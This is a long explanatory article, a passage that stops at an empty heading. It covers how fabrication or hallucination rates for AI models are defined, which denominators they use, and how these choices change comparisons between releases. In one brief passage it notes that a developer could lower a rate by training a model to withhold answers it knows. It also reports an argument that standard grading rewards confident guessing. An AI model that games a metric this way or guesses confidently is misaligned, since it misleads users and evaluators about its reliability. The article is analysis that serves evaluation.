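# Comparing fabrication rates across AI model releases: definitions, denominators and changes of measure

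## What a fabrication rate measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fact. To measure how often a model does this, developers and independent testers ask it a set of questions, grade the answers and publish a percentage, usually called a "hallucination rate". Readers compare these percentages across releases to judge whether a newer model is more reliable.

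In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3, which had a hallucination rate of 33% in the company's own tests, against 16% for its predecessor, o1. Techzine, in *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, reported that o3 hallucinated "about twice as often". The ratio is correct, but the news reports differ on what the 33% is a share of. TechSpot put the rate at 33 percent of "cases", Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up*, at 33% of "questions", and The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, at 33% "of the time". These may be different quantities, because a model can decline to answer, so a share of questions can differ from a share of answers, and a single answer can contain several false claims.

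OpenAI (2025) did not specify the denominator in the system card for o3 (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests). It explained the rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated". The 33% came from PersonQA, a set of questions about people, which OpenAI described as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". The hallucination rate may also be a share of attempted answers, or that phrase may apply to accuracy alone. In a blog post, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he could find no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved "dozens of headlines". OpenAI commented that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones as well as more false ones. If so, some of the doubling may have occurred because o3 declines fewer questions, but how much depends on the denominator.

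### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in 2025 a support bot for the programming tool Cursor told customers they could no longer use the product on more than one computer. The Star reported that the company had no such policy.

Most researchers and companies say "hallucination" instead. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the word for language models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation". A footnote in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024)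 records an objection from commenters that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to software. The objection is a fair warning, and a fabrication in the sense defined above requires no intent to deceive.

The choice of term matters less than how it is defined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". NIST also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same context. Kim and colleagues audited 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. A rate from this literature may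 therefore include responses that openly expressed uncertainty.

### Memory, documents and open-ended answers

Testers publish hallucination rates for three quite different tasks.

The simplest kind of test measures recall from memory. The tester asks the model a short question with one right answer, without giving it documents or a search tool, and checks the answer against the facts. For example, OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Two tests of this kind are PersonQA and SimpleQA, which has about four thousand questions.

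Some tests give the model a document, ask for a summary or an answer based on it, and count the statements that the document does not support, whether or not they are true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that is asked where the Olympics took place according to the document fails if it answers Paris, even though that is where they were held. This is close to the original meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage that the source did not support, and it came to cover plain factual errors only later.

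Open-ended answers raise a further difficulty because a biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims. Liu and colleagues give an invented example in which a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels on alienation and surrealism. The prize went to Jon Fosse, but Murakami does write such novels. A tester who counts responses would score the whole answer as a fabrication, while one who counts claims would find one false claim out of two.

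A model's results on these tasks can differ widely. The Star reports rates for o3 of 33% on PersonQA, 51% on SimpleQA and 6.8% on a news-summary test from the company Vectara, and uses the same word for all three. The ranking of two models can also change between tasks. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of the answers it gave, compared with 27% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In long answers, 71% of GPT-4o's claims were correct, compared with 57% of the Llama model's. The ranking probably changed partly because the Llama model declined to answer more than half of the short questions. A rise on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of a rise on another.

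### The four outcomes of a short-answer test

Short-answer tests show most easily how a fabrication rate is calculated, because each question has only a few possible outcomes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses four. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

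- Correct: the model answers "24.8". The number of such answers on the whole test is C.
- Partly correct: the model answers "25", which is accurate but not at the level of detail requested. The count is P.
- Incorrect: the model answers "28.0". The count is I.
- Abstained: the model gives no specific answer, for instance because it is not certain of the value. The count is A.

The total number of questions is N = C + P + I + A.

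Some testers use fewer categories. OpenAI divides responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, so a grader has to mark "25" either right or wrong. Hedged answers are hard to classify under any scheme. Suppose the model replies that it is not sure, but maybe the value is 28.0. Kim and colleagues count a low-confidence answer like this as expressed uncertainty, along with "I don't know". Jackson and colleagues reserve the last category for responses that give no answer, so their grader would presumably mark the hedged answer incorrect. Because the model did not present 28.0 as fact, the count I can include responses that are not fabrications.

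### The parts of a rate

Readers need six pieces of information to interpret a published rate. The table gives them for the metric Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

| Part | Choice in AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|
| Question set | 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering; an automated agent wrote them and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity |
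| Test conditions | No documents and no tools; the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident; one run through the questions |
| Case definition (the written rule for what counts) | An answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning |
| Grader (the person or model that applies the rule) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, in its September 2025 version |
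| Numerator | Incorrect answers, I |
| Denominator | All questions that the model did not get fully right: P, I and A together |

The denominator in the last row excludes correct answers, so the percentage is neither the share of questions that the model answered falsely nor the share of its answers that were false. The name "hallucination rate" does not indicate this. Jackson and colleagues do state the formula, whereas OpenAI did not state one for PersonQA.

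The case definition has to name the standard of truth as well as the degree of error. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, which is false because the Paris games had since taken place. They classify this as a problem of "factuality" rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned in training. A tester who checks answers against the world would count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that reads the passage and replies that Holmes is fictional contradicts its source but is correct. They want every tester to declare which source of truth applies and which one prevails in a conflict, a sensible demand that researchers often fail to meet. Schmidtová,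 Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations in which people had judged the output, and in 11 papers could not tell what the judges had checked it against.

Graders also differ. Jackson and colleagues compared several models as graders, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and chose Gemini because its verdicts agreed best with people's. Another grader would have produced somewhat different counts from the same answers. Human judges may also disagree with one another, and 27 of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues read did not report how closely their judges agreed.

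### A higher rate from an unchanged model

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A developer puts 100 questions to a model and stores the responses. The model gets 50 right, 10 partly right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. The attempted questions, meaning those on which it gave a specific answer, number 80. Here are three defensible rates from the same responses:

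| What the developer counts | Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers, out of all questions | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Incorrect answers, out of attempted questions | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Incorrect and partly correct answers, out of attempted questions | 30 | 80 | 37.5% |

If the developer publishes the first row's rate in spring and the last row's rate in autumn, both as "hallucination rate", the published figure nearly doubles even though the responses are the same.

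A change of measure can also hide a real decline in performance. Suppose the developer has published 37.5% for this model and then releases a successor. On the same questions, the successor gets 50 right, 10 partly right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. If the developer now goes back to counting incorrect answers out of all questions, the new rate is 30%, which looks like an improvement even though the successor gave 30 false answers and the older model gave 20.

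Definitional drift is a change over time in what is counted in the numerator or denominator of a rate that keeps its name. A factuality regression is a rise in a model's fabrication rate over its predecessor's when both are measured the same way. The spring and autumn figures show drift without a regression, and the successor's 30% reflects both. Scoring both models' stored responses under one rule would quickly separate the two effects, but readers of published rates rarely have the responses. Checking that the written rule has stayed the same is not enough, because new questions, a different prompt or a new grader can also change the rate.

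The comparison behind the April 2025 headlines meets this standard fairly well. OpenAI published the figures for o1 and o3 in the same table, so the measure is unlikely to have changed between them, and o3 did worse on PersonQA by whatever measure OpenAI used. A different denominator would change the size of the regression, measured as a ratio between the two models.

### The comparison with epidemiology

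Epidemiologists have long experience with this problem. In disease surveillance, public health agencies count cases year after year using a case definition, which lists the symptoms and test results a case must have. They revise the definition when a better test arrives or when doctors learn more about the disease, as the United States did for AIDS in 1993. The count can then jump even if no more people are ill than before. Someone reading the series has to decide how much of the jump comes from the disease and how much from the new definition. Readers of fabrication rates face the same decision, and epidemiologists have worked out methods for making it.

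One limit of the comparison favours people who test models. They can rerun an old model on new questions, under a new definition, as often as the budget allows, whereas the population of an earlier decade can be studied only through surviving records and samples. This works only while the old model remains available and unchanged, and a model can change without changing its name. OpenAI warned in the o3 system card that its comparison figures for live models such as o1 came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch.

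The denominators also differ. A disease rate usually refers to a population that exists whether or not anyone counts it, such as the residents of a country. A tester chooses the questions in a benchmark, and Jackson and colleagues chose ones that only an expert could answer. Their rates measure performance on hard questions and give little indication of how often an ordinary user will run into a fabrication.

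## Choosing the denominator when a model may decline to answer

A model can give fewer false answers by getting more questions right or by declining more of them. The denominator determines how much either change affects the fabrication rate. Changing the denominator can therefore widen, narrow or reverse the gap between two releases.

### Three rates and a net score

A tester who has counted the outcomes (C correct, P partly correct, I incorrect, A abstained, N in total) can divide the number of incorrect answers by any of three totals. The names below are for convenience. "Missed" questions are those the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer.

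| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All-question rate | I / N | How often a user who asks a question gets a false answer |
| Attempted-question rate | I / (C + P + I) | How often an answer is false, once the model has given one |
| Missed-question rate | I / (P + I + A) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

When a test has no category for partly correct answers, the attempted-question rate is I / (C + I). AA-Omniscience reports the missed-question rate as its "hallucination rate".

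Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, 100 × (C − I) / N, which runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and a partly correct answer or an abstention counts as zero. They adapted the formula from a suggestion in the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The score hardly changed across ten repeat runs of a sample of models.

In the first round of results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The paper acknowledges this weakness. The same program would have a perfect 0% on the all-question and missed-question rates, and its attempted-question rate would be zero divided by zero. No real model came close to declining every question. The model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Still, anyone reading one of these figures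 needs to know the model's coverage, the share of questions it attempted.

### One set of answers, three comparisons

OpenAI published every outcome on SimpleQA for two of its smaller models, gpt-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) and the older o4-mini. The counts below are per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 | |
| Incorrect | 26 | 75 | |
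| Abstained | 52 | 1 | |
| All-question rate | 26% | 75% | 2.9 |
| Attempted-question rate | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% | 1.4 |
| Missed-question rate | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% | 3.0 |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | |

The newer model does better on all four measures, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. A user who asked o4-mini a question was almost three times as likely to receive a false answer as one who asked the newer model. When o4-mini did answer, its answer was only 1.4 times as likely to be false, because more than half of the newer model's answers were false too.

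Accuracy, the measure most leaderboards use, puts the older model, o4-mini, slightly ahead of its successor, by 24% to 22%. This is misleading because, for every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more and gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

The PersonQA results behind the headlines of April 2025 are harder to work with because their denominators are unclear. OpenAI published only hallucination rates, 16% for o1 and 33% for o3, and accuracy, 47% for o1 and 59% for o3. Suppose first that both measures are shares of all questions and that the grader marked every answer either right or wrong. The remaining questions are then the abstentions.

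| | o1 | o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 59 | |
| Incorrect | 16 | 33 | |
| Abstained | 37 | 8 | |
| All-question rate | 16% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Attempted-question rate | 16/63 = 25% | 33/92 = 36% | 1.4 |
| Missed-question rate | 16/53 = 30% | 33/41 = 80% | 2.7 |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | |

On this reading, "about twice as often" is correct as a share of all questions asked, but the increase is about 40% when only answered questions are counted. The net score drops by only 5 points because o3 also gave 12 more correct answers per 100 questions.

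Accuracy and hallucination rate can't both be shares of attempted questions, because they would then add up to 100% for each model, and they add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3. Two readings that mix the two denominators remain possible. If OpenAI's phrase "on attempted answers" applies only to accuracy, and the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, then 53% of o1's answers were false, compared with 41% of o3's. In that case, o3's answers would be more reliable than o1's, and false answers would have risen only because o3 attempted about 80% of the questions while o1 attempted about 30%. If instead accuracy is a share of all questions and the hallucination rate is a share of attempted ones, o3 gave about 3.2 times as many false answers as o1.

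The first reading, which treats both figures as shares of all questions, is the most natural. It matches how OpenAI presented its SimpleQA results five months later, and it does not imply that o1 declined 70% of the questions. But the card's table has no row for abstentions, which would have settled the question.

### How a better model can get a higher rate

The missed-question rate can make a better release look worse, because its denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right. In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 40. Its successor answers 70 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines 15. The all-question rate falls from 20% to 15%, the attempted-question rate falls from 33% to 18%, and the net score rises from 20 to 55. But the missed-question rate rises from 33% (20 of the 60 questions the first model did not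 get right) to 50% (15 of 30 for the successor).

The next table gives the effect on each measure when a single question changes category and all others stay the same.

| Change in one question | All-question rate | Attempted-question rate | Missed-question rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained to correct | unchanged | falls | rises | rises |
| Incorrect to abstained | falls | falls | falls | rises |
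| Incorrect to correct | falls | falls | falls | rises |
| Abstained to incorrect | rises | rises | rises | falls |

The first row causes the problem. When a model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, its missed-question rate rises, provided it gives any false answers. A developer could also lower the rate by training a model to withhold answers it knows. If the successor above withheld 30 of its 70 correct answers, its missed-question rate would drop from 50% to 25%, though it would give just as many false answers.

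A similar effect appears in the current figures for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the page for a revised question set introduced in October, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference, 12%, is the share of questions it answered falsely. It missed 21% of the questions in total, so its missed-question rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, and the true rate could lie anywhere from 51% to 63%.) About one in eight of the model's answers was false, so a reader who takes "57% hallucination rate" to mean that most of them were is badly mistaken.

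Google's Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest missed-question rates on the same page, at 4%, about a fourteenth of Fable 5.2's. The gap in false answers per question asked is smaller. Missed questions are a subset of all questions, so Argon answered at most about 4% of all questions falsely, against 12% for Fable 5.2. Argon also answered fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis lists no model outside the Fable 5.2 family with a net score above 64, so with this few false answers, Argon's accuracy is at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 therefore gave at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions and at least 7 more false ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does.

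LFM3-1.7B ranked third for lowest rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model can reach that rate without knowing much. If it got 5% of the questions right, got 7.6% wrong and declined the rest, its missed-question rate would be 8%, but most of the answers it gave would be false.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale between successive releases. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model "hallucinates more" than Fable 5, with a rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that Fable 5 gave false answers to 22.0% of all questions and Fable 5.1 to 23.8%. The nine-point rise in the published rate therefore corresponds to fewer than two more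 false answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 also gave nearly two more correct answers per 100, so the net score stayed at 43.

The tester also gave Fable 5.1's coverage, 93.4%, from which we can calculate all four outcomes: 67.2% correct, 2.4% partly correct, 23.8% incorrect and 6.6% abstained. Artificial Analysis loosely described the 72.6% as the share of missed questions on which the model "attempted to respond", but that share is 80%. It includes the partly correct answers, which the formula leaves out of the numerator.

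The denominator makes little difference for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put its hallucination rate at 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy 4 points higher. The headline claim that Astra hallucinates half as much is fair, because the share of all questions answered falsely also fell by roughly half if Sol's accuracy was anywhere between 20% and 60%. Astra's 51% is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 57% because Astra's figure comes from the older question set.

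The specialist newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defined the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but correct and incorrect answers cannot add up to 142% of the same total. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that Gemini did not answer correctly. The model gave false answers to 88% of these, or about 40% of all questions, which fits the article's net score of 13.

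The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 39% and 64% for xAI's Grok 4. Haiku therefore answered 22% of all questions falsely and Grok 39%. But if we leave out partly correct answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were false, against 50% of Grok's. Jackson and colleagues placed Haiku among the models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability". That reasonably describes a model that often declines when it does not know, although the answers Grok gave were more likely to be correct.

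### Why attempted-question rates compare different questions

The attempted-question rate seems well suited to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, but it is a weak basis for comparing models because its denominator depends on which questions each model attempts. A model that declines often attempts mostly questions that are easy for it, while one that declines less also attempts hard ones, so the two rates describe performance on different sets of questions.

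A hypothetical test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions. Model X attempts only the easy ones and gets 6 wrong. Model Y attempts everything and gets 3 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones wrong. On the 60 questions that both models attempted, Y's error rate is 5% and X's is 10%. When each model's rate is calculated over all the questions it attempted, Y's is 23% and X's is still 10%, so X looks far more reliable.

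Published results contain similar pairs. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of people, companies, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from the database Wikidata. A first filter classified each response as matching the subject's description, not matching it (a hallucination), or abstaining. This filter agreed with human judges 79% of the time, so small differences in its results mean little.

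Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, each matched the description in 38.8% of responses. Llama abstained in 31.2% and Gemma in 2.5%. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of all responses and Gemma in 58.7%, almost twice as often. Excluding abstentions from the denominator gives rates of 43.6% and 60.2%, a ratio of 1.4. Robertson and colleagues call both measures a hallucination rate, but use the first in their discussion and the second in their results table.

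On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest error rate on attempted questions of all 25 models, 7.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 8.2%. But GPT-5-mini declined half of the questions, while GPT-5 declined only a tenth. GPT-5 gave a matching response to about 83% of all the questions and GPT-5-mini to about 46%. Calling the two equally reliable would ignore that GPT-5 kept its error rate nearly as low while attempting many questions that GPT-5-mini declined.

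A model that declines often can still be unreliable when it answers. GPT-oss-20B abstained the most, declining 56% of the questions, yet it hallucinated in half of its remaining responses. Robertson and colleagues warn that too much abstention severely limits a model's usefulness, and they recommend that a model at least tell the user where to look when it declines.

If a tester has stored the responses, the easiest way to deal with differing coverage is to compare the models only on questions that both attempted, such as the 60 easy questions above. This removes the difference in question choice, but it also discards the 40 hard questions, on which Y gave 20 false answers. Someone checking a new release for a regression would want to know about those 20, so the false-answer rate on questions that only one model attempted belongs next to the rate on the shared questions.

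A fuller method is the risk-coverage curve, which researchers use for classifiers that may abstain. "Risk" here means the attempted-question rate. The tester needs a confidence score for every answer. One way to get it is to ask the model for a probability, and another is to put the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The tester then ranks the answers from most to least confident and works out the share of false ones among the top 20, the top 40 and so on. For models X and Y the result might look like this:

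| Coverage | False answers, X | Risk, X | False answers, Y | Risk, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 6 | 10% | 3 | 5% |
| 80% | – | – | 11 | 14% |
| 100% | – | – | 23 | 23% |

Y has the lower risk at every coverage that X reached. Its overall rate is high because it answers questions that X would have declined. A developer could fix this by having Y withhold its less confident answers, but only if Y's confidence scores are informative. If the scores were unrelated to whether its answers were true, Y's 60 most confident answers would contain about 14 false ones, the same 23% as the whole set.

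Reading one row of the curve gives a comparison at equal coverage. A tester without confidence scores can get a similar comparison by instructing both models to answer every question. The all-question and attempted-question rates are then identical, and the comparison no longer depends on which questions each model answers. But forced answers measure how accurately a model can answer, and give no credit to a model that would normally have declined.

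A published rate is only one point on such a curve, but it can still limit what the model's risk could be at lower coverage. In the SimpleQA results above, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a risk of 54% at a coverage of 48%. If o4-mini had kept only its 48 most confident answers per 100 questions, its risk would have been 50% in the best case, with all 24 of its correct answers among them, and 76% if its confidence scores were uninformative. The newer model's 54% is close to that best case, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from answering fewer questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini seems to have declined mostly the questions that it would have got wrong.

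### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

All of these methods take the model's willingness to answer as given, though it depends partly on how developers score their models. An OpenAI research paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors argues that the usual scoring encourages fabrication. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention scores zero, the same as an error, while a guess always has some chance of being right. A guess at an unknown birthday is right one time in 365, so over thousands of such questions guessing raises the score. The paper proves that abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors checked used right-or-wrong grading.

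They propose to keep the existing benchmarks and write a penalty into the instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − t(1 − p)

points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than t/(1 + t). With a penalty of 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a penalty of 0, so any guess is worthwhile.

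Penalties for wrong answers have long been used in school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, and in research on fabrication. OpenAI adds that the model should be told the penalty in advance. When a tester penalizes errors without stating the penalty, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model will score best under every penalty unless it is always right. With a stated threshold, a single model can adapt to each one. A tester can then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether accuracy and error rates change as they should, which produces something close to a risk-coverage curve without any confidence scores.

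AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if confident, but doesn't specify how confident. Its net score has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would lose points on average by declining questions it was 50% to 90% sure of. Robertson and colleagues instead gave partial credit for abstaining. In their test, a response earns one point for each correct fact, up to three, and an abstention earns one. A response with one correct fact and two wrong ones therefore scores the same as an abstention, which seems too generous to the response.

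The penalty is also useful for comparing models that someone else has already tested. If one model gives both more correct and more false answers than another, their scores are equal when the penalty is the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in false ones. Below that penalty, the model that answers more often scores higher, and above it the other does. The table applies this calculation to the pairs above, taking the PersonQA figures as shares of all questions.

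| Bolder model / more cautious model | Extra correct per 100 | Extra false per 100 | Break-even penalty | Matching confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini / gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 2 | 49 | 0.04 | 4% |
| o3 / o1 (PersonQA) | 12 | 17 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Fable 5 (AA-Omniscience) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Grok 4 / Claude 4.5 Haiku (AA-Omniscience) | 23 | 17 | 1.3 | 57% |
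| GPT-5 / GPT-5-mini (KGHaluBench, first filter) | 36 | 3.5 | 10 | 91% |

The choice is clearest in the first row, where only someone who considers a false answer almost harmless should prefer o4-mini. In the last row, GPT-5 is the better choice unless the harm of a false response is more than ten times the benefit of a good one. Reasonable people could disagree about the middle rows, which include o3. Someone who values a correct answer about as much as they fear a false one would find o1 and o3 nearly equal on PersonQA, although the headlines suggested a much larger difference.

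These break-even points assume that the models would behave the same under any penalty. At a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's score on the current AA-Omniscience questions would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, lower than the 0 it would get by declining every question. If it had been told of that penalty beforehand, it might have declined many of the questions it got wrong, but the published figures don't show how many.

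A serious objection to this approach is that it forces every response into "answered" or "abstained", when a model can express doubt in many other ways. It may say "probably 1947, but check", leave out a detail it is unsure of, or ask what the user meant. If the grader ignores such hedges, as AA-Omniscience's presumably does, a model that marks its doubts scores the same as one that states every guess as fact, although only the second is fabricating.

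OpenAI's paper concedes the point and calls its own three categories a "false trichotomy". Kalai and his co-authors argue that three categories still improve on two because they allow "I don't know", and that stated thresholds are objective and easy to add to existing tests. They also doubt that numerical hedges would suit ordinary conversation, where nobody says they are 1/365 certain of a birthday. This is a convincing defence of stated penalties over plain accuracy. Stated thresholds also recover some of the lost information, since a model that is 60% sure should answer when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 75%.

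The reply is less useful to someone who wants to know how often a model presents falsehoods as fact, so the grader should also count hedged answers separately. If 8 of a model's 20 incorrect answers per 100 questions carried a clear warning, its all-question rate is 20% if those 8 count and 12% if they don't. Publishing both figures saves readers from guessing which rule the grader followed and helps them avoid mistaking more hedging in a new release for more fabrication.

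### Matching the denominator to the decision

A company that offers a chatbot to customers who cannot check its answers should look first at the all-question rate, because it most closely reflects how many people will be misled. The company also needs the chatbot's accuracy, because a chatbot can achieve an all-question rate of zero by declining every question. The rate must be measured on questions like those the customers ask.

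The attempted-question rate, which excludes declined questions, is the relevant one for a lawyer or doctor whose question the model has already answered. But it is an average over easy and hard questions, so an answer to an unusually hard question deserves less trust than the average suggests.

The missed-question rate suits engineers who plan to pass declined questions on to a search tool or a human expert, because each wrong answer is a question that should have been passed on. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with little knowledge but a low missed-question rate, may work well in such systems. Outside this use, the rate is a poor headline measure, especially for tracking progress between releases, because it can rise when a model learns something new.

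Anyone choosing between two models for a known purpose can use the net score with a penalty they choose themselves. According to OpenAI's paper, a benchmark cannot set penalties by real harm, because the harm differs between applications and users. A single buyer does not have this problem. A hospital might decide that a false dosage does at least nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, while a quiz company might use a penalty of 1.

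To judge whether a new release has regressed, a tester needs both the all-question rate, which shows whether false answers have increased, and the coverage, which shows whether the model has become more willing to answer. To find where the extra false answers came from, the tester has to compare the old and new outcomes question by question. In the invented example of the previous section, the successor gave 10 more false answers than the older model and abstained 10 fewer times. The natural explanation is that it guessed wrong on 10 questions the older model had declined, but the totals would be the same if it had answered those 10 correctly and got 10 others wrong that the older model had right.

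Since these decisions call for different denominators, a developer should publish the counts of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers and of abstentions, with hedged answers marked. Readers can then compute whichever rate they need. OpenAI came close to this for SimpleQA in September 2025, with a table of three lines per model. For o3 on PersonQA, it published two figures but did not report abstentions, so readers cannot tell whether the newer model's individual answers were more or less reliable than the older model's.

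## Counting claims in long answers

Testers publish two kinds of rate for long answers such as biographies, which often mix true and false claims. The claim-level rate is the share of checked claims that are false. The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim, or at least one serious one if the tester sets a threshold. The two rates can change by very different amounts between releases, and the claim-level rate depends on how the tester divides the text into claims.

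### From an answer to a rate

Most testers use some version of a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues described in *FACTSCORE* (2023). They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements that each contain one piece of information) and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score, FActScore, is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports. Grading whole sentences would have been too crude, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Two methods from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, use Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so they can be used for subjects other than biography.

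The tester first splits the answer, usually by having a language model list the claims in each sentence. Each claim has to make sense on its own. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, where FActScore's splitter extracted "His notable film credits include The Game". Nobody can check that without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE has an extra step that rewrites such claims. VeriScore avoids the problem by giving the splitter up to three sentences before the current one and one after it.

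The tester then drops whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and metaphors. FActScore's splitter extracts everything. Min and colleagues had annotators label some facts "irrelevant", but these stayed in the denominator and lowered the score as much as errors did. This mattered most for PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web and often copied irrelevant material from its results. By the published score, 28.5% of its facts failed, but the share is about 15% if we leave out the irrelevant ones. For InstructGPT, an older model without search, the same change lowers the share only from 57.5% to about 51%. PerplexityAI's failure rate was therefore either about half of InstructGPT's or less than a third of it, depending on how the tester treats irrelevant facts.

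Duplicate claims can also distort the count. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would count as three false claims out of four. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts each repeated piece of information once, and its scores agreed better with human scores than when the repeats were left in.

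The tester then checks each remaining claim against a source, but many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted. In a trial by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore combines the last two groups as "unsupported". The fabrication rate for these claims is therefore 45% if all unsupported claims count as fabrications and 3% if only contradicted ones do.

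Finally, the tester combines the verdicts into a score. Min and colleagues calculate the supported share for each response and average these shares over all responses, leaving out those in which the model declined to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes the score as a different quantity, the total number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

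### Pooled rates and averages

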